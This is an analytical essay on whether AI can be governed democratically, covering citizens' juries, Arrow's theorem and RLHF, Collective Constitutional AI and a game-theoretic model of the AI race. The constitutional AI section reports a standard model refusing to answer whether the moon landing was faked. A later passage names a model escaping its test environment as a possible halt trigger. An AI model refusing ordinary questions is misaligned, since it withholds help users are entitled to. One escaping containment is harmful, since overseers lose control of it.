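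Landemore argues that because political problems are varied and unpredictable, no one can say in advance whose perspective will be needed, so the safest course is to include many people. The same reasoning applies to AI. An engineer testing a system for processing benefit claims will measure its error rate, but a claimant may notice at once that the form only works for people with a fixed address.

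The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has little mathematical content. One of its conditions is that wherever the group gets stuck short of the best solution, someone in the pool can improve on it. Given that condition, it is not very surprising that a large and varied group eventually finds the best solution. The model also gives all the problem-solvers the same measure of what counts as better. That may suit a team looking for bugs in a program, but people who argue about surveillance disagree over how much privacy a given gain in safety is worth.

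Hearing from many people is also different from giving them all a vote. Estlund traces the case for larger groups to Aristotle, who thought that the wisest person would decide better after deliberating with the next wisest. Estlund accepts this but asks why the experts could not listen to everyone and then vote by themselves. He assumes here that the wise would do what they thought best for everyone. Without that assumption, a vote has another use, because it gives those in power a reason to listen. The managers of an AI company answer to investors as well as to their own judgement, and could easily thank the claimant for pointing out the problem with addresses and then not fix it.

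The argument from diversity gives good reason to bring outsiders into decisions about AI, especially people who will live with the results. It does not show that everyone should take part, or that a large crowd is diverse in the ways that matter.

### What happened when organisers asked

Experiments with lay panels provide more direct evidence of what citizens can do. The two British citizens' juries on accuracy and explainability, held in 2019, each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and making a decision about criminal offenders. For each use, they chose among three imaginary systems, ranging from one that fully explained its decisions but made more mistakes to one that was highly accurate but gave no explanation.

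Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that the jurors preferred accuracy to explanations for the medical uses, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, and sometimes more, for recruitment and criminal justice. Their reasons were sensible. A stroke patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, but a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and an explanation can help people spot a biased system. The researchers concluded that the public may care less about explainability in medicine than professionals often assume.

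These jurors gave different answers for different settings, with reasons, to a question that specialists often discuss in general terms. AI exceptionalists think lay people cannot do this. The juries had only 36 members and four scenarios, so they are weak evidence of what the British public would say, but they are fair evidence that ordinary people can handle this kind of question.

Meta's Community Forum on generative AI was much larger. In 2023 the company and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In this deliberative poll, participants answered the same questions before and after reading briefing materials, talking in small groups and questioning experts. Majorities in all four countries thought it acceptable for chatbots to use past conversations to improve their answers, and to behave in human-like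 ways, as long as users knew about it. *Democratic AI is Possible* counts these forums among the first steps towards democratic governance of AI. In 2025 the Stanford lab announced another forum, on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), with companies including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal taking part.

Participants in such a poll may change their opinions because they have corrected a mistake, picked up a slant in the briefing materials or gone along with a confident speaker, so a change of opinion does not prove that they have learned something. A comparison with similar people who did not take part can show that the event caused the change, but not that the change was an improvement. To show that, the researchers would need to ask questions with known answers, and they have no such answers for questions of value.

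The organisers of all these exercises also chose the questions. The British jurors chose among three ready-made systems, and they did not have to decide whether hospitals should be buying AI at all or work out a system's error rate themselves. A panel that answers a well-framed question well has not shown that it can define the problem or notice a missing option, which are among the hardest parts of governing. The competence of people who have studied a question for five days also does not carry over to an electorate that has not studied it.

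### Do democracies decide worse?

A sceptic may grant all this and still object that real democracies don't behave like well-run panels. Zimmermann reports hearing this objection repeatedly while writing a book on the subject. Besides misinformation and polarisation, critics point out that the public is open to manipulation and can change course on a whim. Steingrüber and Baum add that anyone who says people know their own interests best must deal with cases in which people seem to have voted against them, such as Brexit and the climate crisis. More discussion doesn't always help, because people who deliberate together sometimes end up with more extreme views, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has found.

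Where these things happen, they are real drawbacks of democracy, not misconceptions about it. Zimmermann attributes many of them to a breakdown between the public and the state. Newsrooms have no money for investigations, activist groups lack resources, and citizens cannot get the relevant facts. Several German states, for example, have adopted police software made by the American company Palantir under bland names such as HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria. Zimmermann argues that the names hide the software's origin and that there has been too little informed debate about whether citizens want it. The remedy is to strengthen journalism and civil society so that the public can have its say before officials sign such deals.

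This is a plausible account of how citizens come to be ignorant, and it fits the evidence from panels, where people given time and information did reasonably well. But in the German case, elected state governments run the police forces that use the software, so it is not a contest between democracy and company boards. The case shows that officials can keep citizens away from a decision, but not what the citizens would have decided.

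Zimmermann's main answer, that control by company boards and technology elites is worse, could mean two things. The first is that boards make worse decisions about AI. Evidence for this would compare similar decisions made by companies and by publics, using an agreed measure of how each turned out. Zimmermann's essay does not include such a comparison. Executives share some of the faults that critics find in voters, such as following fashions and believing what suits them. But companies can correct some mistakes faster than a legislature can, and they lose money when customers leave.

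It could also mean that control by boards is a worse way of deciding, because the people affected cannot remove the decision-makers. Zimmermann does argue for this part, pointing out that private companies are unelected and unaccountable to the public. According to the publisher's description of *Democratizing AI* (2026), Zimmermann defends a "risk-sensitive proceduralist approach". A proceduralist judges a decision at least partly by how people reached it, and so could prefer democratic control even where a board would have chosen slightly better. The comparison leaves open how much better the board's choice would have to be to outweigh that preference.

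The comparison also includes only voters and company boards. Someone who distrusts voters might also distrust Meta's directors, and prefer an expert agency, like those that license medicines, which answers to elected politicians but does not consult the public on each decision. Showing that company boards are worse than voters gives this sceptic no reason to change their mind.

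## The claim that billions of views cannot be combined or built into a model

Citizens who can judge questions about AI well may still disagree about the answers. Some sceptics conclude that democratic control is impossible in principle, because no procedure could combine billions of conflicting views into one decision. Others doubt that engineers could make a large AI system follow such a decision, even if the public reached one. The first objection rests on a famous theorem, while experiments can test the second.

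### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose a company asks the public how its chatbot should handle contested political questions. Under rule A, the chatbot declines to discuss them. Under rule B, it sets out the main positions without favouring any. Under rule C, it states which position the evidence best supports. Three groups of equal size rank the rules differently:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
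|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Each ranking makes sense. Group 1 wants the chatbot to stay out of politics as far as possible, and group 2 wants a discussion, preferably a balanced one. Group 3 wants a straight answer, but would prefer silence to false balance.

A beats B by two to one because groups 1 and 3 prefer it. B beats C by the same margin, with the support of groups 1 and 2, but C also beats A, with the support of groups 2 and 3. Whichever rule the company adopts, two thirds of the public would rather have one of the others.

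The Marquis de Condorcet, author of the jury theorem, also discovered these cycles. Whoever decides the order of the votes, in this case the company, can get any result they like from an honest count of the same opinions. If the company puts A against B and then the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins.

But cycles arise only with certain mixes of opinion. If group 3 came to prefer a balanced answer to silence, B would beat both other rules by two to one. More generally, no cycle arises when the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Some deliberative democrats hope that discussion pushes people towards this pattern by helping them agree on what the disagreement is about.

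### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer voting method would not remove the problem. Arrow considered every method that takes each person's ranking of three or more options and produces a ranking for the group. He asked for these conditions:

- The method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
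- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever everyone else wants.

No method meets all five. Majority votes between pairs of options fail the consistency test, as the chatbot example shows. Most other methods fail the fourth condition, which theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

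The Borda count is one of these. With three options, it gives each voter's first choice two points, the second choice one and the last choice none. With two options, the first choice gets one point. Suppose 60 people want a chatbot to refuse a certain request and 40 want it to give a particular answer, so refusing wins by 60 points to 40. Then someone adds a slightly clumsier version of the answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. Refusing now gets 120 points and the original answer gets 140, so answering wins even though nobody has changed their mind about whether the chatbot should refuse.

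Most chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paid evaluators compare possible answers and pick the ones they prefer. Engineers then build a "reward model" that predicts those choices, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to this process by treating the evaluators as voters and the chatbot's outputs as the options. Mishra concluded that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while respecting democratic norms, even if the evaluators represent the users perfectly.

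Even if no voting rule is uniquely correct, some may still be acceptable. Several rules treat all evaluators equally, and each gives up some other condition on Arrow's list. Arrow's theorem shows that every method breaks a condition for some possible set of rankings, but not how often this happens. A method that rarely breaks one may work well enough.

Mishra draws the stronger conclusion that any model trained with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". Mishra infers this from a theorem about private choices by another economist, Amartya Sen. Sen's example involves a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each decides about his own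 reading, the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't, though both would have preferred the prude to read it. So respecting private choices can conflict with giving people what they unanimously prefer.

That does not follow, because Sen proved only that the conflict can arise, and it depends on people having strong wishes about what others do in private. Liberal democracies often refuse to count such wishes when they give people rights. A company can similarly let users adjust a chatbot's manner for themselves. Mishra's example, in which two evaluators rank three statements about a political party, does not produce the conflict, because one of the statements satisfies both of Sen's conditions.

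### The theorem applies to everyone

Arrow's conditions are not specific to AI, and the number of voters hardly matters. The theorem applies to three friends choosing a film as well as to eight billion people choosing rules for a chatbot. If it made democratic control of AI impossible, it would also make democratic choice impossible in every election with three candidates and every parliament choosing among three bills.

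If Arrow's theorem ruled out democratising AI, it would also rule out the present arrangements, because company directors and expert committees also have to combine different rankings of the options. Only rule by one person meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictatorship, and few people who cite Arrow against democratising AI want that.

AI companies already combine conflicting views whenever they train on many people's feedback. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, as a "hidden ballot box" that often works roughly like a Borda count. The voters in this comparison are the people the company hired to give feedback. Mishra reports that about half of OpenAI's evaluators at one time were Filipino or Bangladeshi, probably because their labour was cheap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning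 For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled judgements of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining preferences and does not express what society prefers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that RLHF can give minorities too little weight. Companies that train this way still face Arrow's problem, and they have picked one of the imperfect methods, usually without examining it.

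### Choosing a method

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) treats social choice theory as a guide to picking a method for combining people's views. Conitzer and colleagues think the field has learned from Arrow's theorem to relax the independence condition and let the group's choice between A and B depend partly on other options. This allows many methods, whose strengths and weaknesses researchers have studied for decades.

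The choice between them can change the winner. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Here the majorities form a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest one, A's win over B, and B wins.

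More counting would not reveal which option these 23 people "really" want, but an organiser can ask which voting rule's faults would do most harm in a particular use. Conitzer and colleagues point out that chatbots often produce several nearly identical answers. This makes the Borda count a poor choice, because near-copies can change which answer wins, as in the example of the refused request.

Dishonest voting calls for similar care. Suppose three evaluators' honest ratings of an answer are 3, 6 and 6 out of ten, which average 5. The evaluator who gave the 3 can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0 instead. If the organisers use the median (the middle rating), it stays at 6 either way. Under every reasonable voting rule, people choosing among three or more options can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly, but some rules make this harder than others.

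Conitzer and colleagues suggest changing RLHF so that a jury ranks each set of answers and a stated rule combines the rankings before the reward model learns from them. Developers could also pick among options at random. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects recent training methods with "maximal lotteries", a 1984 method that sets the probabilities so that no alternative would win a majority against the lottery on average. For the three groups in the chatbot example, each rule would get a probability of one third. Chatbots already vary their answers at random, so a lottery is easier for them than for a parliament, but many people would object if the chatbot gave a neighbour a straight answer to a question it had refused to discuss with them.

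The theorem still matters because, when opinions conflict in certain ways, the result depends partly on the voting rule, and whoever picks the rule has some power over the outcome. Nobody can honestly present such a result as the one thing the public wanted. Mishra sensibly proposes making developers publish their voting rules. They should also choose the rule before seeing the votes. Mishra admits that it isn't obvious how developers could agree on a rule. Countries face the same difficulty with their electoral systems, which they mostly inherited and can change only through those same systems.

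Some disagreements also don't have to be settled by choosing one view for everyone. Conitzer and colleagues compare them to a group that can't agree on a restaurant and splits up for dinner. Similarly, people with different values could use different chatbots. But this won't work for a system that a government uses on all its citizens, such as one that assesses benefit claims.

### From a thousand opinions to a trained model

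Organisers don't need to ask everyone in the world. A random sample of 1,000 people estimates what share of a population would answer yes to a question to within about three percentage points, nineteen times out of twenty, whether the population is a million or eight billion. But a sample this small represents small groups badly. In a worldwide sample of 1,000, a country of eight million people would have about one member.

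The harder part is turning opinions into a model's behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already developed constitutional AI, a method for training a model with written principles. Developers write a list of principles, the "constitution". A language model compares possible answers by those principles, and its choices replace many of the human evaluators' choices in training. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced the developers' list with one from the public. Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation.

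The team recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race because the company's tools did not cover it. They also screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, after pilot tests without this filter produced poor data.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, including "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a constitution could not put into effect, which left 275.

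To choose among these, the researchers used software to sort the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, they multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that did. If 86 per cent of each group supported a statement, it scored 0.74. If 95 per cent of one group and half of the other supported it, it scored only 0.475, even if a large majority of all participants were in favour. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off score at 0.723.

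They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models on the same data, one with the public constitution and one with Anthropic's standard constitution, and kept everything else the same.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and tended to describe good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour. The two models were almost equally capable. The public model answered 72.3 per cent of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test and 85.6 per cent on a school mathematics test, compared with 72.4 and 85.2 per cent for the standard model. It also showed less bias in all nine categories of a stereotype test, including disability, age and race. Human raters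 found no significant difference in helpfulness, but rated the standard model slightly better on harmlessness, by a margin that was only just statistically significant.

The models also behaved differently in conversation. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

This is strong evidence against the claim that public views *cannot* shape a large model. People who could not have built the system wrote principles for it, and the resulting model differed from the standard one in ways that fit those principles, with little loss of quality. The evidence that the model followed them is less direct. Huang and colleagues had no measure of how closely it followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a particular principle. *Democratic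 Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) has since turned each of the 75 clauses in the public's list into 40 test questions and used them to compare models trained on human feedback.

### How the experiment avoided the hard disagreements

Collective Constitutional AI avoided Arrow's theorem by asking participants to approve or reject each statement separately instead of ranking them, so no cycle could arise. But a constitution put together this way can contain principles that clash. A public could approve both "protect free speech" and "avoid offensive content" by large majorities without settling what the chatbot should do with an offensive joke. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model, but many of the disagreements that make politics necessary are about trade-offs.

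Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and took this as a sign of common ground. Some of the agreement probably does reflect common ground, but people agree more easily on general statements than on specific cases, and the selection method favoured statements that both groups liked. The researchers also warn that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more participatory AI, but points out that it involves a kind of majority rule. The method is somewhat better than majority rule, since neither of the two groups could outvote the other. But it protects only minorities that the software identifies as groups. A religious minority making up 3 per cent of the sample would be absorbed into one of the two large groups and could not block anything.

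The public also voted without any prior discussion, and had a say only in how the chatbot answered. The researchers removed the suggestion that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the purpose was narrow. Participants could not ask the company to add such a feature, to refuse to sell the model to the police, or not to build the model at all. Huang and colleagues say that they did not address organisational or governance decisions, and worry that their method might distract from them.

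"Should we build this at all?" is in some ways an easier question to put to the public. It has two possible answers, so Arrow's theorem does not apply and a majority vote cannot produce a cycle. Nobody has to translate the result into a model's behaviour either. In practice, someone usually proposes a third option, such as building the system under certain conditions, and the difficulties return. Still, organisers have chosen to leave this question out. Conitzer and colleagues say that social choice methods can help decide which systems to build.

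### OpenAI's study and later work

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested a different approach. The company already had a Model Spec, a long public document describing how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which opinions might differ. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their reasons, without being asked to read the Model Spec. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

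OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and, separately, an AI system looked for changes that would bring the Model Spec closer to what people wanted, and sent proposals to an internal review.

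The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. The Model Spec is vague in places, so another model might apply it differently. OpenAI also notes that its model had already learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that earlier training rather than from the Model Spec.

The company adopted some changes and rejected others. According to OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, OpenAI clarified that the models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass political targeting. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed this until it had better safeguards.

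The refusal over political content points to a weakness in adding up individual judgements. Someone looking at a single conversation may see no harm in a message written for one voter. The harm arises when a campaign sends ten million such messages, which participants ranking single responses had no reason to think about. But people can consider effects on that scale if someone tells them about it. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have changed their minds.

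OpenAI's study shows that a company can use detailed reactions from people in many countries to revise the rules for a working product. The public's role is to offer suggestions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists collective alignment among OpenAI's ways of getting public feedback, while a range of the company's own staff approve the final text. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds that the big AI companies have explored democratic methods of alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. Whether anyone is bound by the results of these exercises is a separate question from whether the exercises can work.

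In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), researchers asked people which of two automatically written constitutions they personally preferred, and which they thought suitable for governing AI's behaviour towards the whole American population. These are different questions, so a study that asks only what users like does not show what they would accept as citizens.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a procedure for state-funded models in which citizens repeatedly draft, test, criticise and revise the constitution. This would let people see how a principle works in practice before settling on it, which Collective Constitutional AI did not. The paper also uses a simulation to test whether saboteurs could ruin the text. The constitution stayed stable even when half of the citizens were malicious, provided that three quarters of the seats on the deliberating committee went to people acting in good faith.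 However, a hostile group would presumably try to get onto the committee, and real saboteurs may be more inventive than simulated ones.

### Does control require the ability to build?

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* allows that communities might control small, specialised AI systems, but holds that control of large ones "can hardly be democratized" because so few organisations can build them. This argument depends on the premise that people can control only what they can build, but the Austrians who voted against the Zwentendorf nuclear plant could not have built one. The premise would also mean that shareholders and directors have no control over AI. Most directors of an AI company could not train a language model, but they control those who can by appointing managers, setting budgets and dismissing people.

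The ability to build a system is not necessary for controlling it, and it is not enough either. The article itself mentions that companies outsource much of the human feedback work to the Global South. Those workers help to build the model, and their judgements directly shape its behaviour, but they have no say over its purpose.

A more modest version of the premise is true. The participants in Collective Constitutional AI depended on Anthropic's engineers to train the model as promised, and could not have checked the work themselves. If the public orders a company to change its model but has nobody on its side who understands how, the company may issue a statement instead of making the change. Democratic control therefore needs inspectors who have the skill to examine large systems, a legal right of access to them, and a duty to answer to the public. Training and paying inspectors is expensive,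 but far cheaper than building a rival model.

The article's ending is more hopeful than its remark about control. It mentions regulatory measures that governments could take if they had the political will, and calls for people to negotiate the effects of AI collectively, which would ordinarily count as a form of democratic control.

### Using AI to scale up discussion

Polls and websites can collect millions of votes, but discussion is much harder to scale. If a billion people met in groups of six, each group with a human moderator, they would need about 167 million moderators. Some researchers therefore want language models to help moderate and summarise the discussions. Sharoff (2026) reviews several attempts in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*.

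The best-known attempt to combine people's views with a language model is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Researchers adapted a language model to read the opinions of people in a group and draft a statement that the group might accept. The members criticised the draft, and the model revised it. In April and May 2023 the researchers tried this with 5,734 people in Britain, on subjects such as immigration and universal childcare. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer and fairer. Members' opinions also moved closer together than in discussions without a mediator.

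However, opinions tended to move towards the majority's view, even though the revised statements mentioned the minority's criticisms. This shift may be harmless if the majority had better arguments, but people may also have given way to a smoothly written text that most of the group already liked. We can't tell which happened from the shift alone. Sharoff reports a suggestion that developers could train models to raise objections to an emerging consensus.

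Language models can also help people who would otherwise struggle to take part. Researchers in iDem, an EU-funded project, found that 92 to 96 per cent of the sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying for readers such as migrants, elderly people and those with intellectual disabilities. Their system can turn a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" into one about how long babies born in Scotland could expect to live. It could also turn someone's personal story into the kind of argument that officials are used to reading.

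The same tools can also exclude people. Sharoff gives the example of a city council that uses a language model to summarise comments on a building plan. Developers often train summarising systems on news articles and official reports, so the model may misread or skip comments written in informal language, and nobody reading the summary would notice. The people most likely to lose their say are the ones wider participation should bring in.

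A bolder proposal is to have models predict what people would want instead of asking them each time. In another EU-funded project, ADDI, researchers tested six language models at predicting people's choices between policies. All six did better than assuming that everyone agrees with their preferred party on everything, but they were more accurate for liberal, young or university-educated people. Even perfect predictions would not give people power, because they would have no chance to change their minds or refuse.

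Many people don't want AI in these discussions. In a survey of 1,850 Germans, respondents were less willing to take part in deliberation with AI's help, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen such a system at work, so experience might change some minds. But if the sceptics stay away from a discussion about how to govern AI, the remaining participants will be friendlier to the technology than the public is. And if the mediating model belongs to one of the companies under discussion, that company would be summarising the public's complaints about itself. Organisers could instead use an openly available model, keep the original comments for anyone to inspect, and have people check a sample of the summaries against the originals.

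## The claim that democratic control comes too late and lets rivals win

Even a public that understands AI well enough, and can agree on what it wants, might get its say too late. People who think so usually mix several arguments. One is the fatalist argument that a few companies already control AI, so the public cannot. Another is that AI changes in months, while legislatures take years to act. A third is that a democracy that stops to consult its citizens will fall behind rival governments that don't. The first and third arguments partly conflict, because if the companies' control really were unbreakable, consulting the public could not slow them down, and so could not make a democracy fall behind.

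### Fatalism

The fatalist's premise that companies now control AI is largely true. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* describes the usual arrangement, in which companies lease access to their systems while "the control remains with the owner". But it doesn't follow that the same companies will always have control. Standard Oil refined most of America's oil when the US Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. The fatalist needs to add that the AI companies' power helps them keep control, perhaps because they can outspend anyone who lobbies for rules, or because governments have come to depend on their products.

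A self-fulfilling belief can still be a correct forecast, so fatalism about controlling AI may be accurate even if Zimmermann is right that it is self-fulfilling. If most depositors expect a bank to fail and withdraw their money, the bank fails, and anyone who predicted this was right. Telling one depositor that the panic is self-fulfilling would not help, because one person's savings cannot rescue a bank. If expectations are the only obstacle, Zimmermann's reply refutes the claim that the public cannot control AI, but it leaves open the possibility that the public will not do so.

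Suppose a city must hold a vote on facial recognition if 10,000 residents sign a petition, and residents sign only if they expect the petition to succeed. The petition then fails if they expect it to fail, because nobody signs, and succeeds if they expect it to succeed, because enough of them do. One resident becoming more optimistic would not change the outcome. The residents need some public sign that others will act too, such as a running count of signatures. Zimmermann sees this kind of role for journalists and activists, who can "shift what seems politically possible" by making people aware of what is at stake in a new AI tool.

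Fatalism is correct about obstacles other than people's beliefs. For example, once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, public confidence cannot bring them back.

In its description of Zimmermann's book, the publisher urges readers to resist "learned helplessness". Psychologists use this term for people who find that their efforts make no difference and stop trying, even after circumstances change. The term fits only if circumstances have changed, or if the earlier efforts were a poor test of what could be achieved. If past campaigns failed because the companies had far more money, and they still do, then it is reasonable to expect from experience that new campaigns will fail too.

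In a Carnegie Council podcast, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, rejects the related idea that AI is inevitable, arguing that it reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build. She is right, but a fatalist can agree and add that executives make those decisions. Signs that the public is becoming more active are a better answer to the fatalist. In July 2026, *AI & Tech Brief* reported that the push for a moratorium on data centres was going mainstream among Democrats in the US House of Representatives (Guggenheim 2026). Data centres need land, electricity and permits, so local people have something to refuse. A push within one party is far from becoming law, but it is evidence against the idea that the public will inevitably stay passive.

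### Speed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Two Hobbits try to rouse him while an army cuts down his forest. Amodei points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. According to a Tech Policy Press article that favours public participation, people rarely argue openly against democratising AI, but they often sideline the work it involves as too slow, complex or costly.

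The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general version of this problem in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to change it in the right way. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses and habits around it, and changing it is expensive. Brunelle's conference notes, *NeurIPS 2025*, record a speaker's example of this "Collingridge dilemma". Societies could have changed social media in its early years but couldn't imagine its impact, and now the companies are too entrenched for change to be easy.

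The dilemma affects everyone who tries to control a technology. A company's directors cannot foresee the effects of a new product much better than voters can, and they too lose leverage once customers and investors depend on it. So the dilemma gives no reason to prefer directors to voters. Collingridge himself advised favouring choices that are easy to reverse. For example, a health service could start by using software to rank emergency patients in only two hospitals, while keeping enough trained staff to go back to the old procedure. It would then learn about the software's effects before it depended on it.

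The speed of AI development makes late rules slightly less of a problem, because developers replace their models every few months and a rule that comes too late for one model can still apply to the next. Fast replacement helps less with effects that outlast any single model, such as long contracts, lost jobs and people's habit of asking chatbots.

Much of the worry about slow democracies is about statutes, because a legislature that has to pass a new act for each update will always be behind. Suppose a law applies to any model trained with at least as much computing power as today's largest. If developers of leading models use four times as much each year, the threshold will be a hundred times too low in a little over three years, and the law will cover many modest systems that nobody meant to regulate.

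But legislatures can also set up standing bodies and give them powers in advance. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China's aviation regulator grounded the model the next day, and the American regulator followed on 13 March. Neither country needed a new law. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball (2026), who works on strategy at OpenAI, gives a reason to want such bodies for AI. He expects a succession of overlapping urgent matters, and much of AI policy to emerge "amid this clamor". An institution that already has staff, powers and procedures will cope with that better than a committee that starts afresh each time.

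A regulator can act fast without being democratic, since its officials may never consult the public. One remedy is for citizens to decide in advance, without hurry, what should trigger a halt, such as a model escaping from its test environment. Officials could then act on that decision within hours. Citizens' panels can also be permanent. In 2019 the German-speaking community of Belgium set up a standing council of citizens chosen by lot, which picks subjects for larger assemblies to discuss.

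Some people expect changes too fast even for this. In ECPS's *Tom Davidson*, an interview by a research centre on populism, Davidson doubts that deliberation, elections, legal procedures and bureaucracies can keep working when innovation moves at machine speed. If that happens, standing bodies will fail, but so will company boards, which also depend on people meeting to make decisions. Davidson's worry is therefore a reason to slow AI down, or to limit what it may do before people have checked it, but not to leave the decisions to executives. People who make the argument about rivals question whether anyone can slow down without letting a rival win.

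### The race as a game

According to Zimmermann, proponents usually argue that only the big technology companies have the know-how, resources and speed to compete with undemocratic powers, so the public should let these companies decide what to build and when, and let them win the "AI arms race" on its behalf.

A small game with illustrative payoffs shows what the argument assumes. Two countries each choose either to accept oversight, which slows their AI development, or to rush. Each cell gives country A's payoff first and country B's second.

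| | B accepts oversight | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts oversight** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B accepts oversight, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by accepting it too. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by accepting oversight. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each under joint oversight. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same term for the AI companies' position.

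Now suppose that rushing alone is dangerous. A country that rushes while its rival holds back gets 4 if all goes well, but loses 1 if its poorly tested system causes a serious accident. With a 30 per cent chance of an accident, rushing alone is worth 2.5 on average (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1). If the other payoffs stay the same, A now does better to hold back when B does, because 3 is more than 2.5. Joint oversight is now stable, meaning that neither country gains by abandoning it alone.

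Joint rushing is also stable, since a country that holds back against a rushing rival still gets 1 instead of 2. Trust determines which of the two outcomes the countries reach. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p) to A, and rushing is worth 2.5p + 2 × (1 − p). Holding back is better only if p is more than two thirds. In the first version of the game, trust would not have helped, because rushing was always worth one point more.

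The belief that the race forces every country to rush therefore depends on how likely accidents are and how much harm they do. With these numbers, it is false once a lone rusher's chance of an accident goes above 20 per cent. Real accidents would complicate the calculation. They would probably also make rushing worse when a rival is rushing too, which favours caution, but a bad enough accident would hurt the careful country as well.

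Verification can change the result even without accidents. Suppose the table describes each month of a long rivalry, and a country that catches the other breaking a promise of oversight will rush from then on. The cheat gets 4 instead of 3 each month until it is caught, and 2 instead of 3 each month after that. If inspectors catch it after one month, it gains one point and then loses one every month. If they take a year, it gains 12 points first, and the rivalry would have to last another year to cancel that gain. Inspectors can look for the largest training runs, which take huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, but they would find it harder to detect an improvement in software.

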